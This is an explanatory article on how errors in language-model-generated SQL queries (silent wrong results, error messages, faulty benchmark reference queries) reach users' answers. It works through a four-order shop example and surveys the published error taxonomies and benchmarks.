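# How errors in generated database queries reach the answers of language-model systems

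## From a question to a query to an answer

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. SQL is the standard language for querying databases made of tables, and for decades anyone who wanted a figure from such a database had to know SQL or ask a colleague who did. Language models now write SQL well enough that many products let a user type a question, have a model write the query, run it on the database, and have a model put the result into a sentence. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* that the query has to reflect what the user meant and return the right result when it runs. A query that runs but misses the meaning can put a wrong figure in a fluent sentence, and the user, who probably asked in English because they can't write SQL, would have trouble noticing the error.

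### A shop with four orders

A relational database stores data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as a customer or an order, and each column holds one property of it. Identifiers that appear in more than one table link the rows together. Take a small online shop with a table of customers and a table of orders:

| customer_id | name | country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | DE |
| 2 | Bernd | DE |
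| 3 | Claire | FR |

| order_id | customer_id | order_date | amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2025-02-10 | 100 | completed |
| 102 | 2 | 2025-05-03 | 200 | completed |
| 103 | 1 | 2025-08-21 | 50 | cancelled |
| 104 | 3 | 2025-11-14 | 500 | completed |

A third table, `shipments`, has one row per parcel. Order 101 went out in two parcels, so it has two rows. Orders 102 and 104 have one row each, and order 103, which the customer cancelled, has none.

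The model is given a description of the database called the schema, which lists the names of the tables, their columns and the links between them. The shop's schema includes a text column called `country`, but it doesn't show that Germany is stored as "DE" or that the shop's accountants count only completed orders as revenue.

Now someone asks: how much revenue came from German customers in 2025? A correct query is:

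```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
WHERE customers.country = 'DE'
  AND orders.status = 'completed'
  AND orders.order_date >= '2025-01-01'
  AND orders.order_date < '2026-01-01';
```

The `JOIN` line matches each order with the customer who placed it, which gives four combined rows. Of the conditions after `WHERE`, the country condition removes order 104 and the status condition removes order 103. The dates remove nothing because all four orders fall in 2025. `SUM` adds the remaining amounts, 100 and 200, and the database returns 300.

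Why bother with a query at all, when a model can read text? Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents and hand the model the most relevant passages. That works for "what is the returns policy?", because somebody once wrote the policy down. Quite possibly nobody ever wrote down the 300 euros. The figure exists only once something has added up the right rows. With four orders a model could read the table and do the sum itself, but with four million the table does not fit in its input, and a search that fetches the twenty most relevant rows yields the total of twenty rows. A database checks every row against the conditions and adds exactly. (The same holds for graph databases, which store a network of nodes and links in place of tables and have query languages of their own.)

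### The steps in between

Most automatic systems copy the stages a person who knows SQL would use to work through the question. *NL2SQLBench* (Hou, Pei and colleagues) divides the typical system into three modules, which choose the relevant part of the schema, write one or more candidate queries, and revise them. This division does not cover what happens to the result afterwards, which matters just as much to the person reading the reply.

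Choosing tables and columns, which the literature calls schema linking, is trivial in the shop but hard in a large company, where a database may have thousands of columns. A full description of the database can exceed the model's input limit, and long inputs also cost more and make the output worse. Some systems therefore give a model a few worked examples and have it pick the relevant tables. Others narrow the choice in several steps, or have the model draft a rough query and keep only the tables and columns that appear in it. Schema linking also involves matching the question to the values inside the columns. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question about library loans on "Labor Day in 2023", which means 4 September in the United States and 1 May in China, so skill in SQL isn't enough to determine which date the user meant.

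Next the model writes the query. The information it is given varies between systems. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) supply the table definitions with a short description of each column, and where a description is missing they add three values drawn at random from the column. In the shop, three such values would be enough to show that countries appear as two-letter codes. The result is a generated query, which is a database query that a language model has written from a question in ordinary language. Many systems generate several queries and then repair them or choose among them.

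The database runs the query and returns either a table or an error message. For the shop question, the table has one row and one column, containing 300. The software around the model copies this into the input of the answering model, the language model that writes the reply the user reads (often the same model that wrote the query). The answering model may receive only part of a long result. Sarı's *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark* describes a test setup in which a model sees at most 50 rows of any result while it works. The answering model then writes something like "Revenue from German customers in 2025 was 300 euros." Neither the model nor the user can tell from the number 300 which orders it includes.

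Agents, systems in which a model chooses its next action, go through this loop several times. Sarı gives each model tools for listing tables, reading column definitions and running SQL, and allows nine tool calls before the final response. Zhu and Choi allow five turns with the database. In the shop example, an agent might first run a query that lists the distinct country codes, find DE and FR, and then write the query for the sum. It might then fetch the French figure, compute the difference and put both into a report, so that the next step uses the result of an earlier query.

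### Errors that show and errors that do not

Suppose the model writes `customers.nation` where the column is called `country`. The database cannot run the query and returns a message such as "no such column: nation". This is a visible error, a wrong query that the database rejects with an error message. Now suppose the model gets every name right but leaves out the line about completed orders. The database adds 100, 200 and 50 and returns 350. This is a silent error, a wrong query that runs normally and returns a wrong or empty result. The database reports no error because 350 is the correct answer to the query it received.

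*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) calls silent errors "deceptive failures". They are much harder to repair than errors that produce a message, because the message gives the system something to act on. Hou and colleagues note that repair guided by the database's response can fix faulty syntax and missing columns, but not a query that runs without error and doesn't match the meaning of the question.

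### Scoring a query by its result

To find silent errors at all, somebody has to know the right answer. Benchmarks, the standard test sets of the field, get it from people. For each question a human annotator writes a reference query, also called the gold query, and the benchmark treats that query's result as correct. Execution accuracy is the share of generated queries whose result equals the reference query's result on the benchmark's database. Over N questions,

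EX = (1/N) · Σ [result of generated query i = result of reference query i],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two results are equal and 0 otherwise. Comparing results makes more sense than comparing the text of the queries, because one question usually has many correct formulations.

But equal results on one database don't prove that two queries are equivalent. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines two queries as equivalent if they return identical results on every database that has the given schema and satisfies the stated assumptions about the data. Benchmarks can't run a query on every such database, so they use one or a few. If the shop's database didn't contain order 103, the query without the status condition would return 300, just like the correct one. A benchmark using that database would score the query as correct, even though it would return the wrong result the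 first time a German customer cancelled an order.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar case about counting schools in a county. The reference query counts school names, and the generated query counts school codes. SQL's `COUNT` skips empty cells, so if one of three schools has no name on record, the reference query returns 2 and the generated query returns 3. If every school had a name, the two queries would agree.

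Zhu and Choi measured how often these lucky matches occur while training a model on questions from BIRD, one of the benchmarks described below. The training rewarded the model whenever its query returned the same result as the reference query. They then ran a program that searches small databases for one on which the two queries return different results, and it found such a database for 32.8% of the rewarded queries on average. In one example, the reference averages the totals of a customer's orders, while the generated query averages the prices of single items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained only one item. The finding shows that lucky matches can be common, but the 32.8% describes one model's queries during training and can't be subtracted from leaderboard scores.

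Execution accuracy can also reject acceptable answers. One of Sarı's questions asks which state Mercer University is in, and the reference query returns only "Georgia". Two models also returned the university's name and city. The strict comparison marked both answers wrong, although Sarı's jury of three language models unanimously accepted them. For Claude Sonnet 5, the jury accepted 154 answers that the strict comparison had rejected, which raised the model's score by 22.7 percentage points. No person checked the jury's verdicts, and the jury reviewed only rejected answers, so it could only raise scores. Still, a gap that size means a strict score can depend heavily on which columns a model returns.

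### Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

Three benchmarks supply most of the numbers in this field. *Spider* (2018) tests models on databases whose schemas do not appear in the training data. Yale's *Spider 1.0* page describes 10,181 questions, written by 11 students, on 200 databases from 138 subject areas. When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 9.7% on a measure that compares the queries themselves. The top entry for execution accuracy, a less strict measure, dates from November 2023 and scored 91.2%. In November 2020 *Spider*'s maintainers made test suite accuracy their official measure. It requires a generated query to agree with the reference query on several databases per question, which makes chance matches less likely.

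BIRD is closer to working conditions. The page for BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* lists 12,751 question-query pairs on 95 databases totalling 33.4 gigabytes, with values left as untidy as their owners kept them. Many questions come with a written hint that defines a term, like "revenue means completed orders only". Data engineers and database students score 92.96%. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best leaderboard entry stood at 82% in August 2026, barely above the 81.67% with which *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) led eleven months earlier.

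Part of the obstacle seems to be the benchmark, because Jin, Zhu and Kang found many mistakes in its reference queries. Zhu and Choi's trained model scored 94.2% on a set of 498 BIRD questions that experts had corrected, and 93.0% on a version in which only the reference queries were corrected. That is level with the human score, though the people answered a different set of BIRD questions.

Current general-purpose models also do well. In Sarı's test of November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 86.4% and Gemini 4 Argon 78.6%. These scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's 82%, because Sarı used 759 BIRD questions, withheld the hints (which added 8.7 points for the one model tested both ways), and left out questions where the model had picked the wrong database or the reference query looked faulty.

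The Spider 2.0 benchmark uses company data. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page describes 632 tasks on databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, with queries that often run past 100 lines. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, 2025) reports that the first agent built for the benchmark solved 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider. On the leaderboard for the 547 tasks hosted on Snowflake, a commercial data platform, the same kind of agent scored 23.58 with OpenAI's o1-preview, and by spring 2026 the top three entries had scored 90.31, 86.28 and 84.10.

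Those top entries are whole systems built around a model. High scores on the older benchmarks have not reliably carried over to Spider 2.0. DIN-SQL, a 2023 method that reached 85.3% on the original Spider with GPT-4, scored 0.00 on the Snowflake tasks with the newer GPT-4o. One of Zhu and Choi's models got 88.8% of the corrected BIRD questions right, but only 37.0% of the Spider 2.0 tasks that use SQLite, the database software used in its training data.

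## Types of error in generated queries

An error is visible if the database rejects the query and silent otherwise. Several research groups have read hundreds or thousands of wrong queries to work out what was wrong with them. They mostly describe the same mistakes but report very different proportions of each, and some of the errors they attributed to models were errors in the benchmarks.

Four faulty versions of the shop query cover most of the mistakes. Two are familiar: the non-existent column `customers.nation`, and the missing condition on completed orders that turns 300 into 350. In a third, the model asks for customers whose country is 'Germany' when the column holds 'DE', so no row matches and the result is empty. The fourth joins the `shipments` table, which the question doesn't call for:

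```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
JOIN shipments ON orders.order_id = shipments.order_id
WHERE ...
```

Order 101, with its two parcels, now appears twice in the combined rows, and the total comes to 400.

### What a reader must know to see the mistake

The biggest of these hand counts is in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026). They ran four text-to-SQL systems, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on questions from Spider and BIRD. They then spent about 840 person-hours labelling 4,602 incorrect queries and found 27 types of error in seven categories.

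Five of the categories can be roughly ordered by how much a reader must know to spot the mistake. Spotting a syntax error takes no knowledge of the data. A typical one is calling `YEAR()`, which exists in the MySQL database software but not in SQLite, the software these benchmarks run on. A reader can find schema errors, such as `customers.nation`, by comparing the query with the list of tables and columns.

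A reader can spot logic errors from the query alone. One query divided a whole number by another, and SQLite rounded 1.416 down to 1. Another used `=` to compare a column with a list of two values, and SQLite silently used only the first. Spotting convention errors requires some knowledge of the database. One example is a query that uses 'Germany' where the database stores 'DE'. Another is a search for the fastest lap in a column that stores speeds as text, where '91.610' ranks above '257.320' because 9 comes after 2. Semantic errors, the last of the five types, are visible only to a reader who also knows the question. The shop query that returns 350 looks normal unless the reader knows that "revenue" means completed orders.

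The two remaining categories are "others" and "not an error", which covers cases where the benchmark was at fault. The totals below cover all ten combinations of system, model and benchmark and exclude the "not an error" cases. A query can have more than one label.

| Category | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 73 | 2.0% |
| Schema | 316 | 8.6% |
| Logic | 75 | 2.1% |
| Convention | 485 | 13.3% |
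| Semantic | 1,129 | 30.9% |
| Others | 1,577 | 43.1% |

The "others" category is awkwardly large for a classification. It consists almost entirely of 1,457 queries so wrong that the labellers could see no way to correct them by editing.

Syntax and schema errors, which normally produce an error message, make up about a tenth of the labels. Some of them can occur without a message. For example, if a model puts a non-existent column name in quotation marks, SQLite may treat the name as text and run the query anyway.

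The share of errors that produce an error message also shrinks as models improve. For MAC-SQL, one of the systems, syntax and schema errors on BIRD fell from 96 of 786 labels (12%) with GPT-3.5 to 17 of 448 (4%) with GPT-4o. Semantic errors fell by about half, but cases of confusing `=` with a list rose from 15 to 22. Both models are old, but if the trend has continued, a current model's mistakes will very rarely come with an error message.

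### Where the mistake sits and what went wrong

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave every error two labels, one for the part of the query it is in and one for what the model got wrong. The first label is one of thirteen parts, such as `WHERE` (the conditions), `JOIN` (the linking of tables) or `SELECT` (the columns to return). The second is one of six types: table, column, value, condition, aggregation function, and missing or unnecessary clause. For example, writing 'Germany' instead of 'DE' in a condition is a value error in `WHERE`.

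They tested four systems on 2,288 Spider questions, leaving out the hardest. Only one of the four, DIN-SQL with GPT-4, used a modern large language model. It got 304 questions wrong. The `WHERE` part was faulty in 42% of those queries, `SELECT` in 31% and `JOIN` in 20%. Grouped by what the system misunderstood, 33% had a missing or superfluous clause, 31% a wrong column, 27% a wrong value and 17% a wrong table. These categories also overlap. `UNION`, which merges two results, accounted for only 3% of the faulty queries because only sixteen questions needed it, but DIN-SQL failed on ten of those.

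The systems tended to fail on the same questions, though not in the same way. Of DIN-SQL's 304 failures, 280 were on questions that at least one other system also got wrong. On the questions that all four got wrong, their errors were in the same parts of the query in only 7.8% of cases. One question asked for TV channels with high definition, which the database marks with a lower-case "yes". DIN-SQL searched for "Yes", and the others searched for "t", 1 and "definition".

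In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues propose a similar scheme. It classifies each error first by the part of the query that is wrong and then by its cause in the system, so a wrong value in `WHERE` might come from a failure to look up what the column contains. When they applied it to DIN-SQL's errors on Spider, only 1.8% fell under "others". Shen and colleagues had been unable to classify 98 of 240 errors (41%) from the same system on the same benchmark. A difference in the underlying model may explain some of this gap, since Shen and colleagues ran DIN-SQL with GPT-3.5, but most of it seems to come from what each group required of a label. One can nearly always say which part of a query differs from the reference, but it is much harder to find a few edits that turn a wrong query into a right one, and for a badly muddled query there may be none.

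The same group then built a classification of silent errors alone, *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025). They left out other errors because nearly all the mistakes they found in CodeS, a language model trained for SQL, were silent (168 of 170 on Spider and 658 of 667 on BIRD). The classification has nine categories (columns, tables, values, operators, conditions, functions, clauses, subqueries and other errors) and 31 subcategories, many of which distinguish between wrong, missing and unnecessary elements. Column and table errors were the most frequent, followed by condition and value errors.

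Here is how the four shop errors come out under the three detailed schemes:

| Faulty shop query | Shen and colleagues | Ning and colleagues | Liu and colleagues in *NL2SQL-BUGs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| `customers.nation` (error message) | schema: non-existent name | column, in `WHERE` | outside the scheme |
| 'Germany' for 'DE' (empty) | convention: impossible value | value, in `WHERE` | value mismatch |
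| join to `shipments` (400) | semantic: wrong choice of tables | superfluous clause, in `JOIN` | superfluous table |
| no status condition (350) | semantic: improper condition | missing clause, in `WHERE` | missing implicit condition |

*NL2SQL-BUGs* also tests whether models can detect such errors. Its 999 wrong queries and 1,019 correct ones come from three systems' attempts at BIRD questions. Two doctoral students first removed the questions with faulty reference queries. Six models received the question, the schema and a query, and classified the query as right or wrong. Their average accuracy was 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4o identified 85% of the wrong queries but also marked 31.5% of the correct ones as wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same overall accuracy, but it identified 67% of the wrong queries and marked 14% of the correct ones as wrong.

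Naming the error was much harder. GPT-4o identified a missing condition 67% of the time when the question stated the condition, but only 14% of the time when the question implied it, as with the shop's completed orders. It recognised 37% of superfluous tables, the `shipments` error. None of the six models ever identified a wrong type of join. Today's models are well ahead of all six and would probably score higher, but the order of difficulty makes sense. A model can check a stated condition against the question, but to find an implied one it needs information that is in neither the question nor the query.

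### Queries that compute a different analysis

Many questions that people ask at work have no definite translation into SQL, though these schemes assume one. For *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) wrote 250 requests of the kind an analyst might get, about bank accounts and loans, job data from a company, and traffic collisions in New York City. They gave the 236 that could be carried out to an agent built on GPT-4o, which had the schema, column descriptions, statistics about the columns' contents and sample values. They read every query and its result, and found that in 153 cases (65%) the query ran without error but computed something other than what the request meant.

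They sorted the 153 into five groups:

| Group | Share | Request | What the query did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 28% | "severe collisions" | kept collisions with ten or more injured |
| Process over time | 26% | "sustained negative balance" | kept any record with a balance below zero |
| Outside rule | 19% | "reportable incident" | guessed a severity threshold from the data |
| Role of a column | 14% | "most demanding job titles" | ranked titles by how often they appeared |
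| Quantity | 13% | intersections with the highest fatality rate | ranked them by total deaths |

The errors in the last two rows are clear. A count of job adverts isn't a measure of how demanding a job is, and ranking by total deaths favours busy intersections. The right threshold for "reportable incident" is in a regulation that the agent never saw, so it could hardly have got this right except by luck. It could, however, have said that it didn't know the threshold.

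The comparison group is harder to judge. For "unusually large withdrawals" the agent kept everything above 10,000. Mahmud and Kandogan would prefer withdrawals more than two standard deviations above the average. That is a more sensible starting point because it depends on the data, but the request doesn't specify that threshold either, and a bank's fraud department might use a third definition. Some of the 153 are therefore better described as requests with undefined terms that the agent answered without asking for clarification.

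The 65% also depends on how the two of them wrote the requests and on their own reading of each query, which they had no reference query to compare with. They also checked questions that other people had written, and found the same kind of failure in 19 of 31 finance questions from BIRD (61%) and in 88 of 130 questions that BIRD's makers had marked as challenging, drawn from eleven databases (68%). So the problem isn't limited to their own requests. They tested only one agent, so it's unclear whether a current model would fail as often.

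### What a near-human system still gets wrong

Zhu and Choi examined the errors that remained after their trained model matched the human score on the corrected BIRD questions. For each question the model still failed, they took the wrong query it produced most often. This gave 64 cases from 43 questions, because many questions appear in both of their test sets, one fully corrected and the other with only the reference queries corrected.

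| Source of the failure | What was at issue | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | which columns to return, or in what form | 20 |
| Ambiguous question | which rows to include, how to treat ties | 15 |
| Ambiguous question | which column or value a word refers to | 9 |
| Model defect | misread schema or values, usually a missing condition | 12 |
| Model defect | joins, output or aggregation | 5 |
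| Model defect | ignored the written hint | 3 |

The wording of the question accounts for 44 of the 64 cases, or 69%. "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city or in the county, and the model's query and the reference query used different meanings. "Single-bonded molecules" could mean molecules with at least one single bond or molecules with only single bonds. A person asked such a question by a colleague could check which was meant, but the benchmark has one right answer and no way to ask.

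The common pattern in the 20 genuine defects is a reasonable query with too few conditions. The model rarely writes scrambled SQL any more. One question asked for the codes of schools above a certain enrolment, from a table that also contained rows that weren't schools. The reference query excluded those rows and the model's did not. The shop query that returns 350 has the same kind of error.

Zhu and Choi sorted their own system's cases into defects and ambiguities themselves, and the same query can fall into either group depending on what the model was told. For one question that asks for a ratio, the hint in the fully corrected test set specifies the denominator, so the model's narrower denominator counts as a defect. The other test set lacks that part of the hint, so the same reading counts as defensible. Likewise, in the shop example with the missing status condition, 350 is a mistake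 if the model was told that revenue means completed orders. Otherwise, it is one of two reasonable answers. The totals do fit the explanation, though. Both test sets produced ten defects, while the one with the uncorrected questions produced 24 ambiguity cases against 20.

### Graph queries

In a graph database, a link between two nodes is called a relationship, and each relationship has a type and a direction. In a graph version of the shop, a `PLACED` relationship might run from each customer to each of their orders. A query in Cypher, a widely used language for graph databases, specifies the path to match with a pattern such as `(c:Customer)-[:PLACED]->(o:Order)`.

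Chen and Ozsoy (2026), in *CypherGuard*, sort errors in generated Cypher queries into eight families with 32 finer codes. The families come with no counts, but most have a close relative among the shop errors:

| Family | Fault | Nearest SQL error |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | the database cannot parse the query | the same |
| Schema | label, relationship type or property not in the schema | `customers.nation` |
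| Entity | value differs from the stored one | 'Germany' for 'DE' |
| Pattern | path has the wrong shape or lacks a step | missing or wrong join |
| Aggregation | wrong grouping, or the same thing counted repeatedly | join to `shipments` |
| Filter | condition too strict or too loose | no status condition |
| Return | wrong output, order or limit | wrong columns in `SELECT` |
| Direction | relationship followed backwards | usually none |

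Cypher queries can get the direction of a relationship wrong, an error with little equivalent in SQL. A SQL join requires two columns to be equal, and it makes no difference which comes first. In Cypher, reversing the arrow in the shop query makes it a search for orders that placed customers, so the database returns no rows. When both ends of the relationship are the same kind of thing, as with people and their parents, a reversed arrow returns the wrong people. A similar error can occur in SQL only when a table refers to itself, such as a staff table with a column for each person's manager.

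A related error involves relationships that people think of as mutual. Chen and Ozsoy's example is a count of the countries with which Germany has diplomatic relations. Their database stores nearly all such relations twice, once in each direction. A query that doesn't specify a direction, which seems the natural way to write it, therefore counts every partner twice.

The schema family has an SQL equivalent, but the consequences differ. A SQL database normally rejects a query that names a table it doesn't have, whereas a Cypher query with an undeclared label or relationship type can run and find nothing. Errors in seven of the eight families leave the query able to run, which is consistent with the benchmark results. On 2,348 test questions, GPT-5.4 mini without any help wrote queries that ran 93.5% of the time and were right 63.4% of the time, so about five in six of its incorrect queries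 ran without an error.

### Errors in the reference queries

Counts taken from benchmarks are only as reliable as the reference queries. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked the reliability of these queries in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model first tested each benchmark item by running queries on the database. Two of the researchers then independently examined everything it flagged, and they looked for the same mistakes elsewhere. They also included the results of an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

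Researchers found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD items (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 items with public reference queries in the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0 (62.8%). The Spider 2.0 figure is for the benchmark as of August 2025, and the benchmark's makers updated the reference queries that October.

Annotators make many of the same mistakes as models. In the BIRD database of Californian schools, five reference queries lack the condition that separates schools from school districts. Four of the Spider 2.0 queries count rows more than once after a join, as in the shop query that returns 400. One passes latitude and longitude to a function in the wrong order. Some mistakes are about real-world facts, such as a hint that equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", although the K stands for kindergarten.

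An item counts as faulty in this audit if the question is ambiguous or the hint is wrong, even when the reference query is a fair reading of the question. So 52.8% overstates the share of reference queries that are wrong. Zhu and Choi, who used corrected versions of the same 498 items, report that the fully corrected version changes 26.5% of the reference queries, 17.7% of the questions and 19.4% of the hints. Liu and colleagues found far fewer faulty reference queries in a narrower search while preparing *NL2SQL-BUGs*. They had GPT-4o look for them, checked its findings by hand, and confirmed 106 in BIRD's development set (6.9%) and 16 in Spider's (1.6%).

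To see how the mistakes affect scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. After the corrections, twelve systems scored higher and four scored lower. CHESS, one of the systems in the study by Shen and colleagues, rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The rank correlation with the full set, where 1 means the same order, was 0.85 for the uncorrected 100 questions and 0.32 for the corrected ones. Each question is worth one percentage point, so a system can move a few places by chance, but a 19-point rise is too big to be due to chance.

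Mistakes in reference queries can inflate the count of a system's errors. CHESS failed 38 of the uncorrected questions, and 26 of those failures became successes after the corrections. For 14 of the 26, the researchers had also rewritten the question or the hint, so CHESS was in effect answering a clearer question. For the other 12, only the reference query had changed, and in 11 of those CHESS's original query already matched the corrected one. At least 11 of the 38 "errors" were therefore correct answers, so classifying all 38 by type would have meant describing the annotators' mistakes in nearly a third of the cases.

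Shen and colleagues classed 1,905 of the 12,340 queries they generated as "not an error", about half of them because the reference query was wrong and most of the rest because the question didn't settle what to return. But their count includes only queries that disagreed with the reference, so it misses any mistake that the model and the annotator both made. Missing `DISTINCT`, the keyword that stops SQL from counting the same thing twice, is a likely example. Shen and colleagues found only 28 cases, though annotators often forgot the keyword too, and five of the 12 reference corrections that helped CHESS fixed a missing `DISTINCT`. When Zhu and Choi trained a model on uncorrected BIRD data, it used `DISTINCT` correctly in just 5 of the 30 problems that needed it. Such a model would match a reference with the same mistake and be marked correct.

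### Which proportions hold up

Most errors are silent even after allowing for faults in the benchmarks, because an error message can be recognised without a reference query. Shen and colleagues' finding that roughly a tenth of errors are visible already excludes the cases they blamed on the benchmark. For CodeS, visible errors would still be under 3% of the total even if half of the silent errors were the benchmark's fault. Shen and colleagues also found that a reader could recognise 26% of errors on each benchmark without knowing the question, and this share is fairly safe for a similar reason. For example, 'Germany' is wrong for a column of two-letter codes whatever the reference query contains.

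The breakdown of semantic errors is much less reliable. The largest type is returning the wrong columns, with 421 of the 1,129 semantic labels. Another 944 cases were not counted as errors because the question left the form of the output unclear. For each query with an extra or missing column, a labeller had to decide whether the query was wrong or the question was unclear. A slightly more lenient labeller could easily have made wrong columns a minor type. Unclear output was also the largest group among Zhu and Choi's ambiguous questions, and it accounts for the Mercer University answers that Sarı's strict comparison had marked wrong.

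Missing conditions appear in every study, including among the annotators' errors, so they are almost certainly common, but no single percentage describes how common. Shen and colleagues found that improper conditions of every sort (missing, wrong or superfluous) make up 6% of all labels. Missing conditions alone account for about 60% of Zhu and Choi's 20 genuine defects. These figures are compatible because GPT-3.5 made many kinds of mistake, while a model that has stopped making most of them still makes the kind that depends on facts missing from the question.

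The classifications disagree partly because they describe different systems, and a single bug can change a system's error counts. CHESS compared unrelated columns 58 times on BIRD, far more often than the other systems, because a bug deleted the schema columns that link the tables. Its developers have confirmed and fixed the bug, so a new count would be different.

The other reason is that one mistake can be described correctly in several ways. The `shipments` join is a faulty `JOIN` clause, an unnecessary table and a sum over repeated rows. The right repair might be to drop the table or to remove the duplicates, so a labeller classifying by repair could choose either category. Some groups allow several labels for each query and others only one. Mahmud and Kandogan assigned one dominant class to each of their 153 failures, so a query that used both an arbitrary threshold and a raw count in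 place of a rate received only one label.

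## What the database returns for a wrong query

Before a database runs a query, it checks that the grammar is right and that every table and column in it exists. It has no access to the question, so any query that passes these checks gets a result. Each row below makes one change to the shop query, whose correct result is 300:

| Change to the shop query | Result |
|---|---|
| `customers.nation` for `customers.country` | error message |
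| 'Germany' for 'DE' | null |
| 'Germany' for 'DE', counting orders | 0 |
| 'Germany' for 'DE', listing orders | a table with no rows |
| no status condition | 350 |
| extra join to `shipments` | 400 |
| no condition linking orders to customers | 1,600 |

Jang, Bui and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Tuning for Natural Language to SQL with Embedding Fine-Tuning and RAG*, sorted failures in a similar way. They had a language model write queries for 959 Spider questions and classed each failure as an execution error, an empty table or an undesired result. A program can recognise the first two without a reference query, but a check that only counts rows will miss the null in the shop example, because a null sum is returned as a table with one row.

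### What a database rejects

The query with `customers.nation` fails before the database reads any orders. Which other wrong queries fail depends on the database product, because each has its own dialect of SQL and some are much more lenient than others.

Suppose the model omits the quotation marks around the dates and writes `order_date >= 2025-01-01`. The database treats the date as a subtraction, 2025 minus 1 minus 1, which makes 2023, and the end date becomes 2024 in the same way. The PostgreSQL database returns an error because it can't compare a date with a whole number. SQLite makes the comparison anyway, but none of the shop's order dates counts as less than 2024, so no order matches and the sum is null.

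SQLite returns null for a division by zero, while PostgreSQL reports an error. PostgreSQL also rejects a query that compares a column with a list using `=`, a mistake that SQLite accepted in Shen and colleagues' study. Spider and BIRD mostly run on SQLite, so the share of visible errors is probably higher on a stricter database than the tenth or so found earlier. The difference can't be very large, because no dialect reports an error when a query leaves out the condition on completed orders.

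### Null, zero and no rows

Databases compare text character by character, so 'Germany' doesn't match 'DE', and capitalization can matter. Jang and colleagues describe a case in which the model, given a question about food allergies, wrote 'Food' where the column held 'food', and the query returned no rows. In MySQL, whose default settings ignore case, the same query would have worked.

When no row matches, the result depends on what the query does with the rows. A query that lists orders returns an empty table, and one that counts them returns 0. A sum returns null, SQL's marker for a missing value. PostgreSQL's manual names `COUNT` as the exception and warns that "sum of no rows returns null, not zero as one might expect". The rule comes from the SQL standard. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, called it less than reasonable on the project's mailing list and added, "I'd have defined it as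 returning zero, myself."

For generated queries the null is arguably the better outcome, since it looks odder than a zero. But many people who write SQL find nulls untidy and wrap the sum in `COALESCE`, a function that substitutes another value for a null. If a model has learned this pattern, it writes `COALESCE(SUM(orders.amount), 0)`, and the shop query with 'Germany' returns 0, which is also the correct result for a shop that sold nothing to Germans.

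The same wrong value can also produce a figure that is neither null nor zero. A model asked for revenue from outside Germany might write `country <> 'Germany'`, where `<>` means "is not equal to". Every customer meets this condition, including Anna and Bernd, so the query returns 800 instead of the correct 500. For revenue from Germany and France together, the condition `country IN ('Germany', 'FR')` finds only the French order and returns 500 instead of the correct 800.

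*Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more obscure case, involving an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that answers questions about a retailer's supply chain. The agent's database files products by a single letter, which for product number SKU12345XYZ is Z. To get that letter, the agent wrote `UPPER(SUBSTR('SKU12345XYZ', -1))`. `SUBSTR` extracts part of a text, and in SQLite and several other dialects a start position of -1 means the last character. PostgreSQL would return the whole product number. The agent's dialect doesn't support negative positions, but it returned an empty string instead of raising an error. No product is filed under an empty string, so the query matched no rows, and the agent reported that it had found no data.

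The bug affected every query about a single product in which the agent worked out the letter this way, even though the data was in the database. Manual spot checks missed it because the SQL was valid. The researchers' first 36 test questions for this agent also missed it because they covered whole categories or used fixed product numbers. The bug surfaced in six cases after a program generated new test questions and a language model graded the agent's work using the full record of its steps.

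### Totals that are too high or too low

The query without the status condition returns 350 because it lets in an order that doesn't belong. The join to `shipments` returns 400 because it repeats one that does. The rule behind this is that a join returns one combined row for every matching pair of rows:

| order_id | amount | parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100 | first |
| 101 | 100 | second |
| 102 | 200 | only one |

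The error affects some calculations but not others. The average order value comes out at 133.33 instead of 150, while the largest order is still correctly 200. A common fix is `SUM(DISTINCT orders.amount)`, which adds each different amount once. It gives the correct total of 300 here, but if Anna and Bernd had each spent 100, it would return 100 instead of 200.

The same join can also make a total too low, because it drops any completed order that has no row in `shipments`, such as one the customer collected in person. It can also hide another mistake. Order 103 has no shipment, so a query with the extra join leaves it out even if the status condition is missing. If order 101 had gone out in one parcel, a query with both mistakes would have returned the correct total of 300.

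If the model leaves out the condition that links the two tables, the database pairs every order with every customer. The three completed orders total 800, and the query counts them once for Anna and once for Bernd, so it returns 1,600.

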